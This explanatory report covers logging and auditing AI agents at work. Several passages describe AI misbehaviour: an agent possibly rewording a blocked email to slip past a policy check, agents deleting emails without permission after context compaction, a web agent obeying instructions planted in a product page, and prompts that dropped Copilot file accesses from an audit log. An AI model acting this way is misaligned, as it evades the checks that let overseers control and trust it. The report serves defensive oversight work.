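# Monitoring and logging AI agents at work: what the records can and cannot show

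## What AI agents do at work and why employers record it

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools. It opens files, searches databases, runs code and sends messages, usually for an employee. Unlike a chatbot, which only produces text for a person to act on, an agent can send a mistake to a customer before anyone has checked it. Employers therefore monitor their agents (check what they do) and log them (store a record of what they do).

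It is hard to say how many employers have agents to monitor, because official surveys rarely count agents separately. Statistics Canada (2026), for example, puts virtual agents and chatbots in a single category. The closest official figure comes from a Banque de France survey of some 7,000 firms, conducted from late February to early April 2026 and reported in *AI is gaining ground in French firms* (Genre and Parpais, 2026). Of firms with 20 or more employees, 67% used generative AI, and a quarter of those users selected "coding tools, AI agents, etc." That is about 17% of all firms in the survey's scope, including any that use only a coding tool.

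The consultancy McKinsey reports higher figures. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) found that 40% of respondents at organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue reported scaling agents in at least one part of the business, up from 27% a year earlier. At smaller organisations the share stayed at 22%. These figures come from 1,719 individuals answering about their own employers. The Banque de France adjusted its results to represent the sectors and firm sizes it covers, so the French figure is probably the better guide to an ordinary firm. Salesforce's *Agentic Enterprise Index* lists customer service as the top use of agents in the first half of 2025 and looking up records as their most common single action. This is a vendor's account of its own customers, but it fits the case below.

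### How an agent works through a task

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To open a file or send an email, it needs the ordinary code around it, which engineers call the harness. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) uses "scaffolding" for much the same thing, and includes in it extra prompts, memory, tool access and planning aids.

When a worker types a request, the harness combines it with the employer's standing instructions, a list of the available tools and any earlier text that bears on the task, and sends it all to the model. This is a model call. The model may reply with an answer for the worker, but in the middle of a task it more often replies with a request to use a tool. This request gives the tool's name and the arguments to run it with, such as the customer database and an account number. Many models write out some reasoning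 first, called a chain of thought. The harness checks whether the agent has permission, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The tool request, its arguments and the result make up one tool call. The harness then calls the model again with the customer's record in the prompt, and the model produces the next step.

The loop ends when the model replies without calling a tool, when the harness reaches a step limit, or when someone stops it. A long task can produce more text than the model can process at once. Many harnesses then replace the older text with a summary, a process engineers call compaction.

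For record-keeping, the harness matters more than the model because tool calls pass through the harness, which can log each one as it happens. The log can still lack detail, since a script that the agent writes and runs can do many things inside a single tool call. The model's own text is weaker evidence. A closing message that an email was sent is generated text and can be false, so the tool call to the mail program and its result are much better evidence.

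### The customer email

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) builds its argument around a hypothetical case. The case is worth describing in detail because every later step of monitoring can be tried out on it.

1. A worker gives an agent a task that ends in an email.
2. The agent reads customer records and queries an outside service.
3. It drafts the email and tries to send it.
4. A policy check, which is software that compares an action with the company's rules, blocks the email.
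5. The agent changes the text and tries again.
6. This time a person approves, and the email goes out.
7. The next day the recipient reports that the email disclosed something it should not have.

The story contains at least four tool calls: a look-up in the customer records, a query to the outside service, a blocked attempt to send and a successful one. A log that kept only completed actions would omit the blocked attempt, and the rest would look routine.

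Nian and colleagues do not say what the agent changed between the two attempts, and much of the case depends on that. The agent may have removed the detail that triggered the block, in which case the check worked and the disclosure has some other cause. Or it may have reworded the same detail until the check no longer caught it. The researchers point out that an auditor who can see only the database query and the sent email cannot tell clean work from a retry that got around the policy. If the person who approved the second draft did not know that the software had blocked a first one, the approval also means less than it appears to.

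### Logs, traces, reviews and audits

A log is the stored, time-ordered record of events in an agent's work. In a busy firm, it mixes events from many tasks. A run is one execution of an agent on one task, and a trace is the set of log records from that run, linked from the request to the last action. In the email case, the run starts with the worker's request and ends when the email is sent. The complaint is not in the trace because it comes in a day later, through a person and probably into a different system, so somebody has to connect it with the right run.

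Live monitoring checks an agent's activity while it works, in time to alert someone or stop an action. The policy check in the email case is an example. After-the-fact review examines the logs once the agent has acted. It can be done by a person or by a reviewer model, which is a language model that reads traces and flags suspicious ones. Failure attribution is after-the-fact review to find which agent and which step caused a known failure.

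An employer can monitor AI agents live without keeping logs. Chan and colleagues give the example of a messaging app that deletes harmful messages immediately but doesn't store chats. They note that some cloud companies already offered language models to business customers with live checks for abuse and no lasting logs, though Google's version still kept logs for 72 hours. An employer can also easily store every trace without reviewing any of them.

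An audit is more demanding than a review. Nian and colleagues define auditing as reconstructing behaviour from trustworthy evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility. They distinguish auditing from accountability, which is the goal, and from auditability, which a system has when it produces and preserves enough evidence for an audit to succeed. An audit should end in a verdict, but sometimes the log lacks a field that the verdict depends on, such as the approval, and the auditor cannot tell from the record whether the rule was followed.

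This is why the authors consider ordinary engineering dashboards inadequate. A dashboard can list every prompt and tool by name but omit approvals, the category of data involved and the caller's identity. An auditor needs those details, even though an engineer investigating why an agent was slow does not.

Nian and colleagues agree that blocking bad actions matters, but they argue that companies also need records so that somebody can explain a block, trace an action that the software allowed, and establish where a human override came from. In the case they describe, the block worked but the complaint still arrived.

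They also claim that with most agent systems deployed today, no one can establish with confidence what happened, whether the system complied and who was responsible. That may well be true, but the evidence is indirect. It comes largely from a scan of six open-source projects for security flaws, using a tool their own group built. They examined no commercial deployments.

### Who asks for the records

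The problem of overseeing delegated work is older than AI. Chan and colleagues point out that employers already supervise staff and hold performance reviews, and that shareholders rely on financial audits to monitor management. Agents make oversight harder because they can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices. A worker can also give an agent a task that the worker could not do unaided, and even someone looking for a fault may then miss it.

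Several people in a company may read the same trace to answer different questions. The security team wants to know whether the agent accessed anything it should not have, and the email itself matters less to them. If the agent opened forty customer files to write to one customer, they have a problem even if the email mentions none of the other thirty-nine. They can find it only if the log records what the agent read as well as what it sent.

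The manager responsible for an agent's work wants to know whether the agent did it properly. A list of tool calls is little help, because an email can follow every rule and still quote the wrong price. The manager needs the text of the email and the customer's file to compare it with.

The worker who delegated the task also wants to know what the agent did in his or her name. This worker may never have seen the blocked draft or known that it existed. If a colleague gave the approval, the worker has an interest in a record that shows it.

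An outside auditor checks whether the company followed a rule, such as one requiring approval before any email containing customer data is sent. The auditor needs a log that shows whether the approval came before the email, and some reason to believe that nobody has edited the log since. An outside auditor should not take the log's integrity on trust, though a security team that runs its own log might.

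A security team would be happy to record everything an agent does, but workers may want less recorded because the logs also capture what the people using the agents do.

### Identifiers, live monitoring and logs

Chan and colleagues assess three kinds of measure that could supply such information: agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs. They had regulators and the public in mind more than individual employers, and they offer the measures as options for further study, not recommendations. The measures can also apply in a workplace, but they centre on the deployer, the organisation that operates an agent and serves it to users. A deployer can in principle see all of an agent's inputs and outputs, while the provider of a tool sees only what reaches that tool. An employer that runs its own agents is the deployer, but one that rents them from a vendor may depend on the vendor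 for much of the record.

An agent identifier is a mark on an agent's output showing that an agent, or a particular agent, was involved. In a database request, it could be as simple as an extra line in the header. Without an identifier, the database cannot distinguish a query the agent sends under the worker's account from one the worker sends. Chan and colleagues suggest that an identifier could also carry an "agent card" with details such as the agent's goals, its permissions, the tools it can use and the people behind it. A service that receives the card could then refuse agents that do not meet its security standards.

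Real-time monitoring also makes it possible to intervene. The software can flag an action, filter it, or hold it until a person confirms, much as a bank suspends an account when it suspects fraud. It works best for clear rules, such as a ban on using a certain tool, a cap on usage, or a ban on leaking sensitive data. It can also detect patterns across many agents whose individual behaviour looks harmless. But the software has to decide immediately whether to flag something, so it catches only problems that are recognisable in the moment. In the email case, evidently neither the software nor the person who approved the second draft recognised the problem.

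Activity logs record some of an agent's inputs and outputs, in as much detail as the deployer chooses, so that people can review them later. In *Visibility into AI Agents*, a blog post that summarises the paper, Chan observes that people may recognise behaviour as harmful only long after it occurred, as when a company receives a complaint about an email its agent sent. Logs can also improve live monitoring, since a reviewer who finds a new kind of failure in old traces can write a check for it. The deployer's log is better for understanding how a tool affected the agent's overall behaviour, while the tool provider's log may reveal more about the effects of the tool itself. More detailed logs are more useful, but they cost more to store and analyse and expose more private information. Chan adds that information reduces risk only if somebody has the means to act on it.

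Monitoring is much harder when there is no deployer between the user and the agent. Users can run agents on their own hardware or on rented cloud machines, but they must then attach identifiers and keep logs themselves, which some will not do. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, found that 18% of American firms used AI in a business function between November 2025 and January 2026, while workers used it for their tasks in 23% of firms, sometimes without formal adoption by the firm. These figures cover all kinds of AI, and the share that involves agents is unknown. When workers use agents that their firm has not formally adopted, the employer may have no log.

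## Choosing what to record

An employer that keeps a log has to decide what to record before the agent starts work, because nobody can later recover information that the software didn't capture and that left no trace elsewhere. It is safer to list the questions somebody will ask after a complaint and choose the fields that would answer them than to log whatever the software emits by default, as many employers will be tempted to do.

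Nian and colleagues, who devised the customer email case, do this with five questions. They treat an audit's result as a verdict with five parts, each of which sets a condition the record must meet.

1. What happened? The log needs a usable entry for every action that matters: the customer look-up, the outside query, both attempts to send, and the approval.
2. In what context? The log has to preserve the stages of the run, including blocks, retries and handovers.
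3. Did the agent keep the rule? The entries must contain whatever the rule refers to, such as an approval or a category of data.
4. Who was responsible? The log has to link the email back through the mail program and the agent to the worker who set the task, and to the person who approved it.
5. Can an auditor trust the evidence? A log that staff can edit without trace is weak evidence, while one with chained or signed entries makes a change visible.

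Nian and colleagues argue that a system can meet any four of these conditions and fail the remaining one. They offer no formal proof that the list is complete, and they have not yet fully audited any working system this way. The list is still a good guide for choosing which fields to record.

If a trace contains no approval for an email, either nobody approved it or somebody did and the log missed it. Nian and colleagues treat this as an open problem and suggest that the software may have to mark the start and end of each stage. An employer can partly address it by logging an explicit entry, such as "approval not required", where the log would otherwise have none.

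### How one missing field makes a rule undecidable

Nian and colleagues analyze only structural rules, which software can check mechanically. "A person must approve the email first" is a structural rule. Checking a log against such a rule has three possible outcomes: the agent kept the rule, the agent broke it, or the log lacks the information needed to tell, which makes the rule undecidable from the record.

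The paper's main proposition concerns this third outcome. A rule is undecidable if even one field it requires is missing from the combined log entries for the steps that bear on the rule. The proof is short because the paper defines a decidable rule as one whose required fields are all present in those entries. As the paper acknowledges, this is not a deep result, but it matters in practice. A company could log the time, recipient and full text of a million emails and still be unable to check any of them against an approval rule if the log has no field for approvals.

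A log can sometimes show that a rule was broken even when a field the rule depends on is missing. If a rule requires both an approval and a recipient on the permitted list, an email to someone off the list breaks it, whether or not the log records approvals. Even a log with every field may not show whether the rule was followed, because it might contain an approval and a sent email with nothing to connect them, and the approval might belong to a different draft.

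The table below applies five invented company rules to the customer email. The basic log records the time, tool and arguments of each completed tool call. The fuller log adds blocked attempts, the policy check's decisions, and each approval with the approver's name, the time and the exact draft.

| Rule | Fields needed | Basic log | Fuller log |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent may send only one email per task | Run, tool, outcome | Kept | Kept |
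| A person must approve the email before it goes out | Approval, approver, draft approved, times of approval and sending | Undecidable | Kept |
| After a block, the agent must return the task to the worker without retrying | Policy decision, blocked attempt, order of attempts | Undecidable | Broken |
| The agent must mask customer data before it queries an outside service | Category of data read, masking step, text of the query | Undecidable | Undecidable |
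| The approver must see any draft that the policy check blocked | What the approval screen displayed | Undecidable | Undecidable |

The basic log has enough information to decide one rule in five, and the fuller log has enough for three in five. Nian and colleagues call this share the structural policy decidability rate. Even the verdict on the first rule assumes that the log missed no emails. The fuller log also shows a broken rule that the basic log does not, so a company that improves its records should expect to find more violations at first.

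Before anything goes wrong, an employer can take a trace from a routine run and try to decide from it whether the agent followed each of the company's rules. Every rule for which the trace doesn't settle the question identifies a field to add.

The table does not cover the recipient's complaint that the email disclosed something it should not have. Whether it did depends on what the text means and what the recipient was entitled to know, and no approval or timestamp field can show either. Nian and colleagues leave rules that depend on such judgments as an open problem. Here the log can only preserve the sent text and the customer data for a person to judge.

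### Coverage and fidelity

A log can fall short by missing actions or by recording too little about each one. Nian and colleagues measure these two problems separately. Coverage is the share of relevant actions that appear in the log. Fidelity is the average share of required fields that the log preserves for the actions it contains.

Suppose a run includes ten relevant actions, each with six fields that an auditor needs. The log records nine of the actions and keeps three of the six fields for each, so coverage is 90% and fidelity is 50%. The auditor has only 27 of the 60 fields needed, or 45%, even though a vendor could truthfully advertise the product as logging 90% of agent actions.

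Both figures are averages, so neither shows which information is missing. If the approval is among the three lost fields, the company can't check any rule about approvals for any of the ten actions. The damage may be slight if none of the company's rules depend on the lost fields. The one unlogged action could be a harmless look-up or the blocked draft.

Gaps in coverage are easy to create by accident. *Bistable by Construction* (2026) describes one in a logger its authors released for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Claude Code sends one kind of notification when a tool call succeeds and another when it fails. The logger listened only for the first, so it never recorded a failed command. The authors have since fixed the fault. An employer whose logger has the same fault could have no record of the blocked email if its harness treats a block as a failed call.

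Nobody can measure coverage from the log alone, because it doesn't show what was left out. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) proposes comparing the state of the data before and after a run. Every change should match a logged action that was approved and carried out. If a change has no such entry, something bypassed the approval step. The check should also run from the log to the data, to find any entries that the log lists as carried out but that left no effect.

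An employer could check the customer email by comparing the agent's log with the mail server's own list of sent messages. This method works only for actions that change something. Reading forty customer files doesn't change them, so the employer would need the database's access log to check that entry. A blocked email never reaches the mail server, so that entry has to be checked against the policy software's records.

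### What standard logging software records

Few employers will design their log from scratch, and many will use OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that publishes common formats for the records software keeps of its own operation. The basic unit of these records is the span, which describes one timed operation, such as a model call. The project's conventions for generative AI name the fields in a span and grade how important it is to include each one.

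OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires only the type of operation and the company providing the model to be recorded for every model call. Software should add the requested model and a conversation identifier when they are available, and an error type if the call failed. The document also recommends details such as the number of tokens (the units of text a model processes), the model that actually answered, and the reason it stopped.

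The document marks the messages sent to the model, the model's replies and the standing instructions as "Opt-In", so they are recorded only if someone switches this on. The same applies to tool results, because the harness feeds them back to the model as messages. The document warns that messages are likely to contain personal data, which is a fair reason for the default. OpenTelemetry also defines a field for the arguments of a tool call.

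An engineer who takes the quickest route to a working log may not notice that it leaves out prompts and replies. Greptime (2026), a vendor, shows how to connect OpenTelemetry to OpenAI's software with a single line of Python, and notes in a comment that capturing this text has to be enabled separately. An employer that added only that line would know when the agent called the model, which model it called and how many tokens it used, but could not compare the blocked draft with the one that went out.

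The conventions are still changing. The document and OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* both have the status "Development", and the project has since moved the conventions to a separate repository. TrueFoundry, another vendor, reports that content capture remains opt-in under the current conventions, and that they standardise what fields mean but do not make software record them. OpenTelemetry tells the makers of existing logging software to keep emitting the older version by default, so two products that claim to follow the standard may produce different fields. An employer should therefore inspect a real trace from each product before relying on it.

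### Missing approvals and times

In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when someone applies sensible rules to logs that lack the necessary fields. They used only published recordings of agent runs, taken from three collections used in agent security research. They checked these recordings with MonPoly, an existing program that tests a sequence of events against rules about order and time.

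The five general rules each required an approval, consent or confirmation before a risky action: deleting things, disabling protections, moving money, sending data out, and changing settings or operating devices. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers plant instructions in material that the agent reads, the rules flagged 70.1% of the successful attacks and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%).

Most of the false alarms came from information missing from the recordings. Explicit approvals appeared in none of the 6,899 AgentDojo runs, in 6 of the 483 attack sequences in a second collection, and in 2 of 571 records in a third. None of the three collections had real timestamps. Without recorded approvals, the rule "no payment without approval" flagged every payment, and the researchers acknowledge that a simple list of keywords would have done the same. In the banking tasks, where payments are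 routine, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of benign runs.

MonPoly treated a missing approval as a broken rule. Under Nian and colleagues' approach, the same runs would be "undecidable" if the log had no approval field. A live monitor has to allow or stop the payment and may reasonably err towards stopping it. Someone reviewing past runs should distinguish the two outcomes, so that the agent isn't accused of acting without approval when the fault is in a log that has no approval field.

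In AgentDojo the user sends only one message, at the start, so no approval could have taken place later, and the 29.3% figure should not be read as a forecast for an ordinary company. For contrast, Kekatos and colleagues examined τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations in which the agent must ask before changing anything. In 52.5% of 1,980 runs, the user clearly gave permission before the change. The researchers found these permissions in the users' messages, since none of the tools was an approval tool. An employer whose staff approve things by typing "yes, go ahead" will have no record of those approvals if it has not switched on message capture.

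Recording one extra field can help considerably. The researchers added the recipient's identity to the payment rule so that it flagged only payments to someone who had not appeared earlier in the account data. For one model's banking runs, false alarms fell from 44% to 24%, but detection of attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70%. That comparison included only 25 benign runs, but across 700 benign runs from many models, the new rule also reduced false alarms, removing 75 and adding none.

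Attackers could also forge the new field. When the researchers planted one line that listed the attacker as a known contact, 94% of the flagged payments passed the check. They fixed this by accepting a contact only if a look-up made by the agent had returned it, and the same trick then failed every time. For an employer, this means recording both a value and its source.

Kekatos and colleagues end with a list of twelve fields for each event: the time, actor, tool, action, object, recipient, source, approval identifier, session identifier, state before, state after, and a label for how far the source can be trusted. The list is meant for research collections, but it would also be a good starting point for an employer. For the customer email, the employer would need to add the policy check's decision and the text of each draft.

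### What happens inside the harness

A log of tool calls covers the agent's dealings with outside programs. But between model calls, the harness also rearranges the text the model will see next, which can change the agent's behaviour without any tool call. In *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) identify eight points where the harness moves information and argue that ordinary traces omit much of it. Compaction, memory writes, rollback and delegation deserve particular attention.

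Compaction, which replaces an agent's earlier text with a summary, can remove an instruction while the task continues. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent an inbox to tidy and told it to suggest deletions but "don't act until I tell you to". The harness compacted the text when it reached 100,000 tokens, and a scripted message then asked the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unauthorised deletions to 13.

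A tool-call log of those sessions would show the deletions but not why an agent stopped waiting for permission. To explain that, an investigator needs the summary and the text it replaced.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues inserted instructions of this kind into long conversations and research tasks, and on average only 17% survived compaction. The test was hard because the instruction usually appeared once, at the very start of about 100,000 tokens, and many of the conversations were stitched together from separate ones. With 10,000 tokens of one kind of material, about 90% survived. But the researchers also tested 126 instructions that people had written in real software requests, and no compaction method preserved more than 28.6% of them. A short task like the customer email may never trigger compaction, so the risk is mainly in long runs.

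The tested remedy also helps with record-keeping. A small language model read each user message, copied any standing instructions to a separate list, and attached the list to the summary. More than 90% of instructions then survived. An employer that logs such a list before and after each compaction can see which instructions were lost without reading the whole conversation.

Many agents save notes to memory for later tasks, and a note can outlast any record of where it came from. Shah and Kathrotia cite an experiment by Zou, Dong and colleagues in which a web agent read one doctored product page, saved the instructions hidden in it, and later followed them on other websites. The agent would already be misinformed when the trace of the later run began. Shah and Kathrotia want the log to record each note's source, its writer, how far the source can be trusted, and the result of any check on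 it. When the harness merges old notes into a new one, the log should also list the old ones.

Rollback, the harness's undo function, may undo less than it appears to. Restoring a file does not recall an email the agent has already sent. The server that runs the model can also keep working data from the abandoned attempt. In tests by Zhang and Yang, cited by Shah and Kathrotia, this leftover data changed a protected decision in 25 of 63 cases, even though the abandoned text was no longer in the prompt. A company that rents its model may be unable to see this data, in which case it should say so in the log.

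Approvals need special care because a retry after a rollback can reuse an earlier approval. Shah and Kathrotia recommend storing each approval outside the agent's text, along with the number of times the harness has used it. In the customer email case, that count would show whether the harness used the approval for one email or several.

When one agent delegates part of a task to another, an investigator who has only the second agent's tool calls can see, for example, that it queried a customer database, but not who asked it to. The log should record the delegated task, the data and permissions passed with it, and the result returned.

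### Testing a fuller log

Shah and Kathrotia built a harness that records all eight kinds of transfer and compared it with two simpler logs. They constructed 240 runs, half of them benign. Each of the other 120 contained one of six kinds of fault, with 20 runs per kind: planted instructions with a forged source, instructions lost in compaction, merged memories that had lost the limits on their use, approvals reused after a rollback, incomplete rollbacks, and sub-agents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled untrusted data.

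In the results below, recall is the share of faulty runs that the checks detected, and false alarms are the share of benign runs that they flagged. Exact-step attribution is the share of faulty runs that were traced from the record to the step where the fault began.

| Record | Recall | False alarms | Exact-step attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls only | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Standard OpenTelemetry spans | 23.3% | 35.0% | 10.8% |
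| Transfer records, mechanical checks only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Transfer records, with checks by a model | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The researchers designed both the faults and the scheme that detects them, so a high score was to be expected. Most of the faults occur at points that their scheme records and a tool-call log does not. The 16.7% for tool calls is 20 runs out of 120, the same as the number of runs with a single kind of fault. The tool-call log would have done better if the researchers had chosen more faults that show up in tool calls, such as emails to forbidden addresses. The experiment shows that these faults can occur without leaving enough evidence in an ordinary log, but not how often they occur at work. The paper says the scheme still needs testing on live systems.

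The checks on standard spans raised false alarms on 35% of benign runs because the spans held no lasting record of approvals, so approved privileged actions looked unauthorised. Kekatos and colleagues had encountered much the same problem with other people's recordings.

Shah and Kathrotia also removed groups of fields from their scheme to see how much each contributed. Without the fields that link each piece of text to its source, exact-step attribution fell from 98.3% to 48.3%. Without those for approvals and server data it fell to 65%, and without the comparisons of text before and after compaction it fell to 83.3%. The ranking depends on their mix of faults, but it is a reason not to treat source labels as optional.

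The extra records are small and quick to write. They averaged 524 bytes, so a run with a thousand transfers would generate about half a megabyte. Writing one typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond. These figures exclude the full text of prompts and drafts, which takes up far more space and must be kept in a protected store. They also exclude the model-based checks, which require an extra model call.

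An employer can adopt these measures in stages. Shah and Kathrotia suggest starting by recording each tool call with its arguments, time and approval, then adding source labels, then compaction and merged memories, and finally rollback. For a company whose agents mostly do short tasks like the customer email, the first step is the most urgent, provided it covers blocked attempts as well as successful ones. A company whose agents work for hours or keep notes between tasks has reason to add the others soon.

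## Capturing actions and linking them to an agent and a person

Software can capture an agent's activity in the agent product, at a gateway in front of the model, at a gateway in front of the tools, on the worker's device, or in the system the agent acts on, such as a mail server. Each capture point records a different part of what happened with the customer email, so an employer that relies on only one will have gaps in its records.

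| Capture point | What it can record of the customer email | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agent product | The worker's request, both drafts, the tool calls, the approval | Whatever the maker leaves out or leaves switched off |
| Model gateway | Prompts and replies, including the text of both drafts | Whether a tool really ran, and approvals given outside the conversation |
| Tool gateway | The look-up, the outside query, both attempts to send | The worker's full request, and any action that avoids the gateway |
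| Worker's device | Programs, files and network connections on that computer | Agents that run in the cloud, and the reason for an action |
| System acted upon | The customer files opened and the email sent | The blocked draft, and often the fact that an agent was involved |

A company can record its requests to language models by routing them all through a single service, called a model gateway. The company that hosts the model can often supply a similar record. Microsoft's *Enable Diagnostic Logging for AI Services and Agents* describes a log for models hosted on its Azure cloud that can include prompts, replies, token counts and content filter results. Most tool results also appear in these records, as part of the next prompt. But the model's request to send an email does not prove that the mail program sent it, and if a run stops straight after a tool call, the result may never reach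 the model or appear in the record.

A tool gateway is better placed to record actions. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026) describe an open-source example in *AEGIS*. Their software intercepts each tool request before it runs, sends the tool's name and arguments to the gateway, and suspends the agent until the gateway allows the call, blocks it or refers it to a person. The gateway logs the decision in all three cases, so a blocked email leaves an entry. It does not record calls made outside the software it monitors, which a script written by the agent could make. An employer can make such calls harder by keeping passwords away from the agent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), for example, describes a design in which a separate machine authorises agents' actions and the agent's own software holds no keys.

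Many companies already run security sensors on workers' devices to report suspicious activity. Some agents run their code in a virtual machine, an isolated computer simulated in software, and a sensor outside it may detect little of what happens inside. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine on staff computers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans*, companies can now place their own sensor inside the virtual machine, though the feature is in beta and does not cover sessions in the cloud.

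The log of the system an agent acts on is the best evidence of what took effect, because it does not depend on the agent's software. For example, a mail server's log can confirm that an email went out even if every other record is missing. It usually can't show why the email was sent, or whether the worker or an agent sent it.

### What the vendors' logs contain

Azure AI Services, Azure OpenAI and Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, each have their own logging mechanism, and Microsoft tells customers to configure all of them. A company that configures only one may have no usable record from the others. It also has to set how long to keep the data. The default is 30 days, which Microsoft considers too short for most security investigations. If a recipient complained about the customer email after six weeks, the record might already be gone.

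Azure SRE Agent, which investigates faults in companies' cloud systems, logs events automatically. Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* lists nine types of event, including tool calls, handovers between agents, and a person's approval or rejection of a proposed action. For each tool call, the agent logs a start entry with the arguments and an end entry with the result, so a reviewer can find calls that never finished. A shared trace identifier links all the entries from one request.

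The fields that Microsoft lists as common to every event identify the agent and the conversation, but not a person. Microsoft does not list what the approval entry contains. Before relying on this log to show who approved an action, an employer should approve a test action and check whether the approver's name appears.

Anthropic offers two quite different records of Cowork. One is a live stream of events in the OpenTelemetry format, which a company can send to its own monitoring tools. According to Anthropic's *Monitor Claude Cowork activity with OpenTelemetry*, the stream covers tool calls, connected folders and errors. It also shows whether the user approved or rejected an action, or existing permissions allowed it automatically. Anthropic sends nothing until an administrator supplies a destination.

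Even then, current versions send only metadata by default. An entry shows that the agent called a tool and whether the call succeeded, but not the arguments. Administrators can add the text through a setting on each worker's computer, but this does not affect sessions that workers start on the web or in the mobile app, or scheduled tasks in the cloud. If a worker started the customer email from a phone, the stream would contain neither draft, whatever the company's settings.

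For sessions on a worker's computer, the program that sends the events also runs on that computer by default, so events may never arrive if the computer cannot reach the company's log server. Anthropic notes that event numbering restarts when a session resumes after a pause. An investigator who sorted a session by event number alone could therefore put an approval before the block that preceded it. Sorting by time first avoids this, and the investigator can use a shared prompt identifier to see which events followed from which request.

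The other record is the Compliance API, which lets customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plan retrieve transcripts. Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes these as the user's prompts, the model's replies, and the tool calls with their results. They include the text that the stream omits by default. But according to Anthropic's reference page, transcripts of cloud sessions omit images and the model's thinking, so if the agent worked from a picture of a customer's file, the transcript would not include it.

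Anthropic's training material *Visibility* warns that the Compliance API has transcripts of sessions on staff computers only if the company had the API switched on at the time. The same applies to the activity feed, a list of events in the company's account. For customers using Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy rules, the API returns only the last 30 days of Cowork sessions that ran on staff computers. Companies on the cheaper Team plan have the event stream, which Anthropic says does not replace audit logging for compliance.

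### Gaps that vendors have disclosed, and one that a customer found

Cowork's records used to be much more limited. In March 2026, Anthropic's *Use Cowork on Team and Enterprise plans* stated that Cowork activity did not appear in audit logs, the Compliance API or data exports. It told companies that needed audit trails for compliance not to use Cowork for regulated work. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork* called this its most critical concern, and the university kept the agent disabled for all its users.

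Anthropic has since closed most of this gap. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced a beta that returned full session records for both products, except for sessions that customers ran through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's clouds. Harmonic Security's *Securing Claude Cowork* dates the general release to 26 August 2026 and adds that the downloadable audit log still contains no Cowork events. Harmonic is a security vendor with an interest in such gaps, but its claim is easy to test by running one Cowork task, exporting the log and looking for the task there.

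A company that rejected Cowork in the spring for lack of records should reconsider it, and one that accepted it then may be unable to recover records of months of activity. Which records exist depends on the product, the plan and the date, so a company can learn very little from a vendor's general assurance that it "supports audit logging".

A fault can also leave a gap in the log that no documentation mentions. Zack Korman of the security company Pistachio described such a fault in August 2025 in *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You*. When someone asked Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, to summarise a file, the audit log normally recorded that Copilot had accessed it. Korman found that the log omitted the access if he told Copilot not to link to the file in its answer. Microsoft fixed the fault that month but chose not to notify customers.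 The fix could not restore the missing entries, and companies that didn't know about the fault had no reason to doubt their older logs.

Employers can check for such faults themselves by creating a harmless test file, asking the agent to open, summarise and quote it in several ways, and confirming that each access appears in the log. They should repeat the test after updates, which can introduce new faults.

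### Agents that act under a worker's name

A log can include every action and still attribute some to the wrong actor. If an agent uses a worker's account, its actions appear under the worker's name in the database log and on the mail server. This is especially likely when the agent controls a browser, because the worker is often already logged in to the relevant websites. Anthropic notes that Cowork's browser traffic appears to websites to come from the user's own device, even if the user is directing the session from a phone elsewhere.

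Attributing an agent's actions to a worker can harm the worker as well as the investigation. If the agent opens forty customer files and the database records them all under the worker's name, the company might accuse the worker of snooping. A worker who did open the files could also blame the agent. The database log alone cannot show which of them opened the files, but the agent product's log may show this if its times match the database's.

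One remedy is to give the agent its own account and permissions. Microsoft's *Securing MCP* describes a tool gateway that goes further (MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools). Each agent receives a cryptographic identity, which it proves with a secret key, and the gateway identifies the agent on every tool call. The company can then withdraw one agent's access without locking out a worker.

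When an agent has its own account, the logs may not show who it works for. An entry that names only "sales agent 3" does not show which of twenty sales staff set the task. An investigator who searches only under a worker's name can also miss sessions owned by agents. Anthropic's interface for listing Cowork's cloud sessions has a user filter, but it excludes every session owned by an agent, according to Anthropic's *List remote sessions*.

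The record therefore needs to name both. South, Marro and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), using delegation tokens. A delegation token is a signed digital permit that names the person, the agent and what the agent may do. For the customer email, it could work as follows:

1. The worker logs in and gives the agent the task.
2. The company's identity system issues a token that allows this agent to read one customer's file and send one email for this worker before five o'clock.
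3. The agent presents the token to the customer database.
4. The database checks the signature and the limits, and logs both names.
5. The mail program does the same when the agent tries to send the email.

If the agent then tried to open the other thirty-nine files, the database could refuse. Even if it didn't, its log would show that the agent had exceeded its permission, so the worker would not appear to have opened the files out of curiosity.

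A delegation token shows an auditor only what the worker allowed at the start. Nian and colleagues object that it doesn't cover the rest of the run. In the email case, the token would show that the agent had permission to send an email, but not that anyone had approved the second draft. As evidence of approval, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, recommend a signature that ties the approver to the specific action. A name typed into an approval field is much weaker evidence, since any software that can write to the field can enter a name.

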